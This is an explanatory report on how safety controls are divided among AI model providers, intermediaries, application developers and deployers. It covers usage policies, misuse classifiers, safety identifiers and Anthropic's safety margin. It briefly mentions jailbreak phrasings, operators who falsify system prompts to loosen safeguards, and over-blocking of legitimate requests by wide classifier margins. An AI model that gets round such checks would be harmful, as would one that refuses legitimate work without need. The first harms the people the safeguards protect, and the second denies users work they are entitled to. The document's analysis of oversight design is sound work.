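# Where safety controls sit when many applications depend on a few AI model providers

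## What lies between an AI model and the person using an application?

Many products sold as AI contain no AI model of their own. A bank's help desk, a contract summariser and a homework tutor may all pass what their users type to the same general-purpose model, which is trained on text broad enough that it can draft a letter, write code or answer a medical question without separate training for each. Building a leading model is so hard and expensive that only a handful of companies do it, and nearly everyone else pays to use their models.

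Renting a model creates a chain of organisations between the model and the user. Each can apply safety controls, meaning anything that makes a harmful answer less likely or catches it before it does damage. The *model provider* trains the model and gives others access to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the largest providers. Others access the model through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets one program send text to another and get text back. An *application developer* builds a product on a model it did not train. A *deployer*, such as a hospital or a bank, puts that product to use, and is sometimes the same company as the developer. *Model-access intermediaries*, such as cloud platforms, resellers and routers, often sit between provider and developer and sell access to other companies' models.

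The chain can run longer than that. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study, point out that several firms may adapt a model one after another or side by side. They also add a "recipient" at the far end, who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in producing it. A loan applicant whose form a bank clerk runs through a model would be one. (Readers who go to the legal literature should watch the vocabulary. Reed and colleagues use "developer" for the company that trains the model and "deployer" for the firm that adapts it.)

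### The path of one request

In a hypothetical case, a regional pharmacy chain has a chat assistant on its website. A small software firm built the assistant, sells it to several chains, and rents the underlying model through a cloud platform. A customer asks the assistant, "How many of my sleeping tablets can I take at once?"

1. **Login and age check.** Before any text goes to a model, the pharmacy's website establishes who is asking. The chain can require an account, compare the date of birth with its prescription records and keep under-18s out of the chat. Only the pharmacy holds those records, so no company further up the chain can do this part.

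2. **The developer's input filter.** The message arrives at the software firm's server, which runs its own checks. The crudest is a list of phrases that bring up a crisis-line number and stop the message there. A better one is a small classifier trained on real pharmacy chats.

3. **The system prompt.** The model will receive one long text, and the developer supplies most of it. At the top go standing instructions, the system prompt, which the server sends along with every request: discuss medicines only, take doses from the attached leaflet, refer anyone who asks about exceeding a dose to a pharmacist. Below them the server pastes the leaflet for this customer's tablets and the earlier messages in the chat. The customer's eleven words come last.

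4. **The intermediary.** The cloud platform confirms that the software firm has a valid account and forwards the text. It may keep a log or apply filters of its own, and a router may also choose which model gets the request.

5. **The provider's classifiers.** Separate, smaller AI systems check the incoming text for content that the provider forbids, and can block it. A question about sleeping tablets is ordinary, and would almost certainly pass.

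6. **The model's training.** The provider has trained the model to decline some requests and to answer others with care. That disposition lies in the weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. A developer can steer it with instructions but cannot open it up and edit it.

7. **The way back.** The answer goes through the provider's output classifier and the intermediary to the developer's server. A filter there might compare every number in the answer with the leaflet, and hold the answer if they disagree.

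8. **Human review.** The pharmacy can send held answers to the pharmacist on duty. It can also have someone read a sample of yesterday's chats, which is cheaper but finds a mistake only after a customer has read it.

Of these eight steps, only the model is unavoidable. Someone has to build each of the other controls, and a developer can send a user's text straight to an API with no system prompt or filter.

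A chat with one question and one answer is also no longer typical. Agents are programs that carry out a task in many steps and call a model at each one. They now generate 80% of all tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on OpenRouter, a router that offers developers hundreds of models, according to *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a market report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. When an agent runs the path above two hundred times to finish one job, nobody reads the two hundred answers, so the last step on the list shrinks or disappears.

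### What each layer can see and change

| Layer | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text of requests from a great many applications, unless an intermediary keeps it back | The weights, its own classifiers, who may hold an account |
| Intermediary | Requests from its own customers, often to several providers' models | Routing, logs, extra filters, access |
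| Application developer | All traffic in its own product, plus every document it attaches | System prompt, filters, tools, choice of model |
| Deployer | Its own customers or patients, and often what happened to them afterwards | Who may use the product, staff review, whether to use it at all |
| User | Their own situation and the answer on the screen | The wording of the question, personal settings, whether to act on the answer |

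As a general rule, each party in the table sees and controls roughly what it manages, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, a 2026 conference paper by Neumann and Singh. The provider therefore sees activity across many applications but very little detail about each one. If somebody finds a phrasing that gets round the model's safeguards and uses it in forty unrelated applications on one day, only the provider is in a position to notice the pattern. But the provider won't know that the pharmacy's customer collected two months' supply that morning unless the developer included that information in the request.

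The software firm, by contrast, could attach the collection record, and it knows that its users are patients rather than pharmacology students. But if the model starts giving looser answers about doses after an update, the firm can observe the change but cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. It may not even learn of the update until complaints arrive.

Companies mostly don't pass the missing knowledge along the chain, according to Reed and colleagues, who give three reasons. Companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably out of commercial confidentiality. A company may also have created a risk without knowing it. And some risks come from the way two companies' technologies interact, so they appear only once the system is in use. A contract that requires the provider to disclose known weaknesses would help with the first problem but not the third, because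 the weakness doesn't exist until the technologies are combined.

The paper's account of what each company knows is uncomfortable for small developers. The companies that train models know their limitations and failure modes, but not how they will eventually be used. The firms that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they work in exactly the settings where harm occurs. Microsoft, which funded the research, is a large cloud host with an obvious stake in how responsibility is divided. If anything, the paper's main proposal, to bring the upstream companies within the scope of regulation, runs against that interest.

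Anyone can download and examine a model's open weights, but Neumann and Singh note that an auditor who studies them closely may still be unable to see the software that other companies have built around the model.

### Why a safe model does not make a safe application

Suppose the model in the pharmacy's assistant behaves perfectly. It gives the dose from the leaflet, then warns against alcohol and against taking a second tablet later in the night. But the developer has capped answers at forty words so that they fit on a phone screen. The cap cuts off the warning, and the customer sees only the dose. Testing the model would reveal no fault, and the cap is a reasonable design choice.

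Neumann and Singh call this kind of compounding a *cascade*. They sort the things that components do to a request or an answer into five types, and all five occur in the pharmacy:

- augmentative changes add information, like the leaflet;
- behavioural changes alter how the model handles its input, as the system prompt does;
- contextual changes bring in the individual user's history or preferences;
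- restrictive changes remove or block something, which is the job of every filter;
- presentational changes affect format and length, and the forty-word cap is one of these.

Different companies make these changes, which can reinforce or cancel one another. One layer's instructions may recommend a practice that another layer's instructions forbid. The model then receives both, and whoever later investigates a bad answer has to work out which one the model followed.

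The paper's worked example is a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work. An outside AI service reads the messages together and classifies them as a mental-health crisis. That result triggers a crisis plan, an open-weight model writes a therapeutic reply to match, and the employee's passing stress leads to a formal report at work. The harm is the overreaction, which built up from one step to the next. No component produced forbidden text, so a classifier looking for it would have let everything through.

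The example is a thought experiment, and the paper does not measure how often such things happen. Its case against current testing practice is stronger because it rests on how auditors work. Auditors of models mostly run standard benchmarks under controlled, repeatable conditions, so they would not encounter the forty-word cap when testing the pharmacy's model. Auditors of applications examine the finished product and treat the model inside as a black box. They could well find the missing warning, but they would have trouble identifying whose component removed it, and they can miss components that switch on only in certain conditions. The people who could fix the fault may then never learn that they are responsible for it.

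Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They describe a problem of missing information, which would remain even if every component worked well with every other. Their main example is phishing, the use of fake emails to lure people to a harmful page. A phishing email reads like an ordinary email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email never sees. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write all emails, including legitimate marketing emails.

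Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are general questions about synthetic biology. A propagandist can ask even a truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories, then add the misleading frame. A model that judges such requests by their text alone will allow some misuse and refuse some people who meant no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream, where the attack arrives. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

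Whether a safety control belongs in the model depends on whether the harm is visible in the output itself. The essay names sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text as exceptions, where the output is a problem however it is used and training the model to refuse makes sense. A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, rejects blanket statements in either direction and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is not useless.

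Two things limit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument today. First, they wrote when a request was usually a single question. An agent that writes the email, builds the page behind the link and sends the messages also handles the malicious part, so a model working as an agent may have much more of the context than the essay assumes, although a careful attacker can still split the job over several accounts. Second, the essay is mainly about misuse, while the pharmacy's most likely failure is a wrong or incomplete answer to an honest customer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that studying models makes sense for harm that comes from relying on a flawed model's advice.

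They do credit the provider with one advantage. A company that hosts a model can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which is far easier than judging each request as it comes in. It can't do this when someone downloads the weights and runs the model privately.

### The same model in an app and through an API

Providers also build their own applications, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude app. A provider can add a system prompt, a search tool and extra checks to its own app without adding any of them to what API customers receive. A dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026 shows how much this difference may matter.

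The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a large test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match the wording voters use, and by late October they had collected 151,872 answers. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In addition, 5.9% could have made somebody miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

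In NPR's November 2026 report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, Anthropic responded that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Facts about voting change, and a model's training data won't include a polling place that a county moved last week, so the model needs web search to find it. Web search is a tool attached to the model, not part of its weights, and a developer who uses the API has to switch it on. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes the company's own test of more than 200 midterm questions, each in three variations, in which its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 started a web search 92% and 95% of the time. The test measured how often the models searched, not whether their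 answers were right. The sample questions Anthropic quotes are about who is running, while the nonprofit's worst results were on questions about how to vote.

If the nonprofit is right about the web interface, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate, and the fault lies in the model or in how the app uses search. The public evidence does not settle whether the nonprofit is right. Either way, Anthropic assumes in its reply that a customer who reaches the same model through the API may not have the safeguards in Anthropic's own app. If our software firm's engineers tried the model in the provider's app, liked its careful answers about medicines and signed the contract, they would have tested a different product from the one they were about to build.

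### How few providers there are

Three companies receive nearly all the money that businesses spend on model APIs. Menlo Ventures estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had 55% of this spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, for a total of 95%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, for a total of 88%, so the market has become more concentrated. The three companies took 69% of all the money that businesses spend on using AI, including finished applications, up from 50%.

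The report draws on a survey of nearly 400 US business decision-makers, conducted by the polling firm Morning Consult between 8 and 26 September, according to the Chinese business journalist 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026). Menlo Ventures also has a financial stake in which company wins. It is an investor in Anthropic, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026).

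A survey by a rival investor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), produced a different ranking. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gave OpenAI about 56% of spending, based on an earlier survey of 100 executives at very large companies who were still looking ahead to 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out that a16z is an investor in OpenAI. Each investor's survey therefore puts a company that investor backs first. Part of the gap may come from what the surveys measured, since a16z asked about all spending on models, while Menlo Ventures' shares cover only APIs.

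The two investors barely differ on how concentrated the market is. The executives in the a16z survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to hold a combined 89% share in 2026. That agreement matters more than how the providers rank when deciding where safety controls should sit, and neither investor has an evident reason to invent it.

The market looks less concentrated when measured by customers than by spending. In the a16z survey, 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in live products or operations and 44% used Anthropic's. a16z also cites a panel of about 1,000 companies from the data firm Yipit, in which around 85% had adopted OpenAI and nearly 55% Anthropic, so at least about four in ten must have adopted both. These companies have some diversity of providers, but that doesn't mean any one application can run on either provider's models.

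Spending figures also overstate the share of traffic that passes through the big three. In Menlo Ventures' figures, open-weight models account for 4% of spending but 19% of usage, because they are much cheaper. 岳 gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. Safety controls act on requests, so usage is a better guide than spending to what a closed provider's classifiers can reach. By that measure, about a fifth of business use is already outside their reach.

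In coding, the largest market for AI applications, the chain from provider to user is often shorter than the pharmacy's. Businesses spend $34 billion a year on AI coding tools, of which $24 billion goes to coding agents from the AI labs, up from $1 billion a year earlier. For these agents, the company that trained the model also wrote the system prompt and chose the tools, and it can see both the requests and the product around them. Independent coding tools, at $10 billion and growing, still depend on another company's model, often a direct competitor's.

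## What do model providers require of the applications built on their models?

A software firm that builds on another company's model accepts the provider's usage policy as part of its contract. The policy lists what customers may not do with the model and sets conditions on some of the uses it allows. The firm behind the pharmacy assistant would be bound by the policy even though it rents the model through a cloud platform. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers.

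A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it, and the pharmacy's customer hasn't agreed to one. Providers therefore make the developer answer for its users. In the May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard agreement with business customers, the developer promises not to break OpenAI's policies or let its end users break them. It is responsible for all activity under its account, including what people do through its application. If a user breaks the rules, OpenAI can ask the developer to suspend that user's account, and can suspend it directly if the developer is slow. OpenAI can also limit or suspend the developer's own access if the developer breaks the rules. If a third party brings a claim against OpenAI over the application, the developer has to cover the costs.

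So the software firm needs its own terms that repeat the important bans, and some way to notice when a customer ignores them. The firm also has a financial reason to use safety controls. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI protects API customers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, unless the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety and filtering features.

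### From approving applications to monitoring them

OpenAI used to review applications before they went live. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), the company clarified in February 2021 that it did not permit tweet and Instagram generators, and in March it added detailed requirements case by case. By November the policies listed uses that OpenAI "almost always approved". In March 2022 the company reorganised the policies around "App Review".

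OpenAI then dropped this system in about two weeks. From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their applications but could launch without waiting for an answer. From 9 November, they no longer had to register them, and OpenAI said it would look for violations using automated and manual methods. ChatGPT came out three weeks later. In October 2025, the company adopted one set of policies for all its products, so ChatGPT users and developers building on the API now follow the same rules.

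Under the old system, the pharmacy's software firm would have had to describe its assistant to OpenAI before any customer used it. A reviewer could have asked who would use it and how it responded when somebody mentioned taking extra tablets. The text of a single request rarely includes this information. Mistakes could also do little harm at the time of review because the product had no users yet.

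Reviewers see only a developer's plan. The developer can then build a different product, or rewrite the system prompt the day after approval, and monitoring has some chance of catching both. Review also delays every harmless application along with the few dangerous ones, which would have become a serious problem as the number of developers grew. OpenAI no longer requires anyone to register what an account is for, so it has to work that out from the traffic once the application is running. The changelog doesn't include the number of applications that reviewers turned down, so it is hard to judge how much protection the change removed.

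OpenAI again requires approval in advance, but for intermediaries. Since 20 November 2026, anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, has first needed OpenAI's review and approval. Routers and resellers are the obvious cases. A company does not need approval merely because its application uses OpenAI's models to power its own features.

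OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) states its rule on reselling access in one line, without a reason or criteria for approval. The likely reason is that thousands of developers may send requests through one router, and to OpenAI they can look like a single very busy customer. A developer that OpenAI has banned could also return through the router under another name. OpenAI can't vet every application, but it can vet the much smaller number of companies that resell its models. The 2025 agreement already forbade customers to resell access to their accounts or trade API keys, so only the formal review is new. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also bans unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is sending them.

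OpenAI has not said how much a company must add to a model before it counts as an application developer rather than an intermediary, so the boundary will probably cause arguments. For example, a coding tool that lets users pick a model from a menu and type whatever they like has features of its own, but it also gives third parties nearly direct access to the model.

### Three policies side by side

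Google splits its rules between the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers its AI products in general, and the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which developers accept when they build on its Gemini models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses (examples) | Weapons, malicious hacking, fraud, real-money gambling, political campaigning | Weapons, malicious hacking, fraud, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, sexually explicit content | Violent extremism, malware, fraud, pornography, tracking people without consent |
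| Human review or disclosure | Review of high-stakes steps in areas such as credit, jobs, housing and medicine | Review and disclosure for advice and decisions in 11 areas; public chatbots must disclose that they are AI | Human supervision of automated decisions that damage people's rights in high-risk areas |
| Minors | No age-inappropriate content, dangerous challenges, or sexual or violent roleplay | Extra guidelines for products that serve minors | No applications aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them |
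| Regions | Separate list of supported countries | Supported regions only, under a separate policy | Available regions only; paid service required for users in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK |
| Training other models | Not for models meant to replace OpenAI's | No training on outputs without permission | Not for models that compete with Google's services |
| Exceptions | Case by case, for approved partners | Some government contracts; verified security and life-science users | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or large public benefit |

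Anthropic's regional limits also cover ownership. In September 2025 the company stopped serving businesses, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by firms based in places it does not support, such as China.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban child sexual abuse material, help for terrorists, malware and fraud. They differ on ordinary commercial products. Anthropic and Google forbid erotic fiction for adults, while OpenAI's list of banned uses contains no general ban on sexual content. OpenAI and Anthropic allow a homework tutor for fourteen-year-olds, subject to conditions, but Google's Gemini API terms do not.

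Providers' requirements can change quickly, as their rules on political software show. OpenAI bans campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic used to ban both, but users complained that this blocked policy research and civic education. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. Anthropic has since dropped the targeting rule too. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new texts and did not find the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" in the new one.

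Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) keeps the ban on deception and gathers scattered rules into a new section on deceptive campaigns. The company wrote the section after it caught state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites.

### The pharmacy assistant under each policy

Whether the assistant may answer the customer's question about sleeping tablets depends on whose model it uses.

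The requirements a developer must meet can depend as much on how it accesses a model as on which model it chooses. Google's Gemini API terms, for example, forbid developers to use the service in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. Those terms do not govern direct use of Google's cloud platform, so a different contract applies to a firm that rents a Gemini model there.

OpenAI's rule is vaguer. It bars anyone from offering a tool that gives tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", but doesn't define "appropriate". A pharmacist who reads every answer would surely count, and one who approved the system prompt once and looks at a few chats each week might. OpenAI's service terms also say that its products are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

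Anthropic goes into the most detail. It treats recommendations about medication, including the dose, as high-risk. A qualified person with the power to change the recommendation must review it before it reaches the customer, and the customer must be told that AI produced it. General information is exempt, and so are explanations of advice that a qualified person has already given, so the pharmacy's assistant can probably tell a customer what the prescription label means. But if the customer writes, "I took one at nine and I'm still awake, can I have another?", a pharmacist must review the reply first because it applies to that person's circumstances.

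To meet that requirement, the software firm would have to build a filter that tells the two kinds of question apart, hold the second kind, and make sure a pharmacist is on duty to answer. Reading a sample of yesterday's chats would not be enough. Anthropic has therefore decided part of the application's design through a sentence in its contract, although it builds none of those parts and may never see them.

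Some of Anthropic's other requirements are deliberately one-sided. An insurer may let Claude approve a claim in full without human review, where the law permits, but a human must review any refusal or reduced payment. This protects the claimant, while the insurer, which can look after its own interests, bears the cost of a wrong approval.

When its model is used with machinery that could injure someone, Anthropic requires the equipment itself, or a controller that works independently of the model's output, to enforce limits on things like speed, force and dose. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service.

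OpenAI has widened its review rule as agents have become more common. In its *Usage policies* (2025), the rule covered the automation of high-stakes "decisions". Since November it has also covered actions, transactions, submissions and other steps. An agent that submits a benefits form arguably makes no decision, but it can still ruin someone's application. All three providers hold the customer responsible for what its agents do. Google also tells developers not to automatically bypass requests for human confirmation, even though doing so would be the easiest way to make an agent faster.

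### What a developer can adjust

A policy tells the developer what it may build. The model and its filters also come with settings, some of which the developer controls.

Anthropic trains Claude to give different weight to instructions from different parties. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, an *operator* is whoever builds on the API and usually writes the system prompt, and a *user* is whoever types into the finished product. Operators can restrict what Claude does (for example, to answering questions about medicines), switch on some behaviour that is off by default, and set limits within which users can adjust its behaviour.

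Anthropic's own limits take precedence over instructions from both operators and users. An operator can give Claude a different name and personality, but it can't have Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks or withhold basic safety information when a life is at risk. Nobody's instructions are supposed to unlock help with mass-casualty weapons.

These levels depend on training, and Claude usually can't verify what an operator writes. If a system prompt describes the users as hospital pharmacists, Claude may speak more freely about overdoses, even if the description is false. The contract supports the training, because an operator who lies to get around a safeguard breaks the usage policy and can lose their account, but only if someone discovers the lie.

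Filters outside the model work similarly. Google lets Gemini developers choose their safety settings and holds them responsible for the choice, but may require a review of applications with looser settings. In 2025, customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud could adjust the sensitivity of its content filters but needed Microsoft's approval to turn them off. Anthropic runs two programmes, one for cyber security and one for life sciences, through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards. A company that tests its clients' networks, for instance, needs help with attacks that a general filter should block. In these cases the provider still approves customers before they start, much as OpenAI did in early 2022, but only where a mistake could do serious harm.

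### The ban on training rival models

Each provider also restricts how customers may use its models to build other models. OpenAI's rule, the longest, bars customers from using its models or their outputs to prepare training data, write practice tasks, score answers or filter examples for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. The ban applies even if someone else trains the model.

OpenAI justifies the rule on safety grounds, arguing that training on its outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. The worry is reasonable, since a developer can copy a model's skill at chemistry without copying its refusals. But the rule addresses this worry only loosely, because its test is whether the new model competes with OpenAI's. It forbids a careful competitor to train a well-protected chatbot on OpenAI's outputs but allows a customer to train a narrow model with no safeguards, provided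 that the model is no substitute for OpenAI's. The rule therefore protects OpenAI's business at least as much as the public.

Anthropic's wording has a different problem. It forbids customers to "use outputs to train an AI model" without permission, and doesn't limit this to rivals. The pharmacy's software firm might want to train its small input filter on old chats, which contain Claude's answers. Read literally, the policy requires the firm to ask Anthropic before it builds a better safety control. Anthropic probably doesn't want that, and the firm's contract may well allow the training, but a cautious lawyer would tell the firm to ask.

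### Private rules with public effects

A model provider's usage policy governs some of the same activities as laws on credit, medicine or elections. Legislatures write those laws and courts interpret them, but a single company writes and interprets its usage policy and can change it at about a month's notice. Anthropic gave 35 days' notice for its latest version and OpenAI gave 30. Because there are so few providers, their policies determine what much of the software industry may offer.

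Kevin Klyman's 2024 survey, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, covered 30 developers and counted 127 different restrictions in their policies. It was early to object that developers alone decide what is acceptable and rarely explain how they enforce it. Most of the policies' wording has changed since, but the objection was more about who sets the rules and how openly they enforce them than about the wording.

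The newest policies give critics more to object to. Rijo points out that Anthropic used to act if it "learned" of a violation and now may act if it suspects one. Anthropic also added warnings and limits to its list of responses, so a suspicion need not lead to a ban. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids attempts to bypass its safeguards without permission. Both rules make sense against attackers, but they also let each company decide which outsiders may look for faults in its product.

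Some of the rules may exist largely to shift blame. OpenAI revised its language on professional advice in October 2025, and the law firm Baker Donelson concluded in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the changes "essentially attempt to limit liability". The firm explained that the tools would answer legal and medical questions as before. Developers can learn from a ban who will be at fault, but it doesn't mean that the model will refuse.

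Private companies also set the exceptions to these requirements. OpenAI can release chosen partners from some restrictions, and Anthropic can tailor its terms for government customers. In its dispute with the Pentagon, the two uses Anthropic refused to allow were mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. Both people who want companies to set such limits and people who think only elected governments should set them can cite this case.

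The providers reply that their rules add to the law rather than replace it, and that they listen to feedback. OpenAI lets anyone who thinks it has made a mistake appeal, and says it revises rules that turn out to be too strict. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and says it consults outside experts, policymakers and civil society. Providers can also act quickly. Anthropic's new section on deceptive campaigns appeared a month after its report on the fake news sites, far sooner than most legislatures could have acted. Because the three policies differ, a developer who dislikes one can often switch to another provider.

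That reply is fairly good for customers. Anthropic loosened its political rules when users objected, and a company that pays for millions of requests can negotiate its own terms. The reply is much weaker for people outside the contract. The human-review rule is meant to protect people like a loan applicant whom a bank turns down on Claude's recommendation. But the applicant has no agreement with Anthropic, may never learn that the bank skipped the review, and would usually have no right to enforce the rule. Anthropic could enforce it, but only if it found out that the bank had skipped the review.

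## How do providers detect and stop misuse inside other companies' applications?

A provider's classifiers check only the text that passes through its systems. If a bank skips the human review that its contract requires, the requests it sends to the model will usually look the same. When a classifier raises an alert, the provider has to decide whether to act against the request, the user who typed it or the company whose application sent it.

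### Why a single alert proves little

Harmful requests are rare, so even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones each day.

- Real alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
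- Real alerts as a share of all alerts: 95 ÷ 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

A provider that banned people on their first alert would wrongly ban about 105 people for each person it banned correctly. If better engineering cut the false-alarm rate to a tenth, there would still be about ten false alerts for every real one.

Counting alerts per user helps much more. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 users who send 100 each, and just five of those users send all the harmful ones. An honest user sets off a false alarm about once every ten days. If false alarms fall at random, about 15 honest users will have three or more on any given day, but on most days none will have four. Each of the five misusers will have about 19 alerts a day. A rule that acts on a user's fourth alert in a day therefore catches all five misusers and very few honest users.

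In practice, though, false alarms cluster among users who have legitimate reasons to ask alarming questions all day, such as a toxicology student or a company that tests the security of its clients' networks. These users will exceed any limit on the number of flagged requests, so providers also use warnings, human review and the programmes for approved customers described earlier.

The provider also has to be able to tell an application's users apart. An application that sends a million requests a day sets off about 1,000 false alarms daily, give or take about 30. One misuser adds 19 more alarms, too few to notice in the total.

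### OpenAI's steps from a warning to a cut-off

In its guidance for developers, OpenAI sets out a procedure for GPT-5 that reacts to repeated hits. Classifiers sort each request by risk, and then:

1. If an organisation's requests reach the high-risk level repeatedly, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
2. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. From then on, every request fails.

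The "organisation" is whoever holds the account. If the pharmacy's software firm rented its model directly from OpenAI, repeated misuse by one customer of one chain could make every chain the firm serves lose the assistant. The warning would go to the firm, so a pharmacy might not learn of the problem until its assistant stopped working.

OpenAI has a milder measure for individual users, which is to hold back an answer while it runs further checks instead of showing the text as the model writes it. If the answer fails the checks, the user sees none of it. Few alerts are real, and a separate OpenAI help page tells people who receive a notice about "multiple flags" that the notice alone doesn't mean the company has found a violation.

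For now, the GPT-5 procedure blocks users mainly over suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains the separate rules for hacking. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, the customer temporarily loses access to the model while OpenAI reviews what happened. The page also mentions seven days, but apparently as the length of the restriction, since it tells customers who need access sooner to contact support. OpenAI says it is still calibrating these systems and will sometimes flag legitimate security work.

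Some customers have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests after answering them. OpenAI runs additional checks on each request from these customers and may cut off a suspicious answer partway through. Presumably it does this because it has less history to review, so it relies more on judging each request as it arrives.

### Blocking one user instead of the whole application

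A *safety identifier* is a code that a developer attaches to each request to show which user sent it. The developer makes the code by hashing the user's email address or customer number, which turns it into a scrambled string that is always the same for the same input. OpenAI can then see that one user of the pharmacy's assistant has set off 19 alerts without learning who that user is.

OpenAI recommends that developers send user identifiers but doesn't require it. Under its cybersecurity rules, though, a developer that sends none may lose access for its entire organisation. If the developer sends them, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* adds that identifiers help developers themselves trace abuse to a user.

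Intermediaries can pass the codes on. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway through which developers reach many providers' models. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026), the gateway forwards each code to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and keeps it with the request if another provider has to take over. Without the code, the provider might act against all of the developer's traffic.

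Identifiers have several weaknesses:

- A blocked user can open a new account with the application and get a new code. OpenAI asks developers to prevent this, but it can't do so itself.
- OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier. It reserves these blocks for violations it is highly confident about, but if it makes a mistake, an honest customer stays locked out under that code.
- If a user hasn't signed in, Vercel tells developers to send a code for the session, which identifies a visit and not a person.
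- Each developer creates its own codes. Unless two developers hash the same email address in the same way, OpenAI can't tell that a user of the pharmacy's assistant also uses a homework tutor.

The developer also decides what to send in the identifier field. Identifiers are useful when an honest developer has a dishonest user, but a dishonest developer can enter anything.

### Anthropic's safety margin

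Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with stricter classifiers than any of its earlier models had. The underlying model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted to offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

Anthropic explained in July that the classifiers sort cyber security requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, mostly help attackers. High-risk work includes breaking into a client's network to test it, which is legitimate if the client has agreed. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block both groups. Low-risk work includes scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet, and benign work includes debugging and installing security updates.

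A classifier with its boundary set exactly between high-risk and low-risk requests would sometimes let a dangerous one through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company deliberately sets the boundary so that its classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra blocked range the *safety margin*. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only harmless requests.

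Suppose a wider margin raises the imaginary provider's catch rate from 95% to 99% and its false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%. The provider would then miss one harmful request a day instead of five, but block about 90,000 more legitimate ones. That tradeoff would be absurd if each block led to a ban, but it is easier to defend if the user only gets a somewhat weaker answer. Anthropic set up Fable 5 to work this way. When a classifier blocked a request, the user received a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead.

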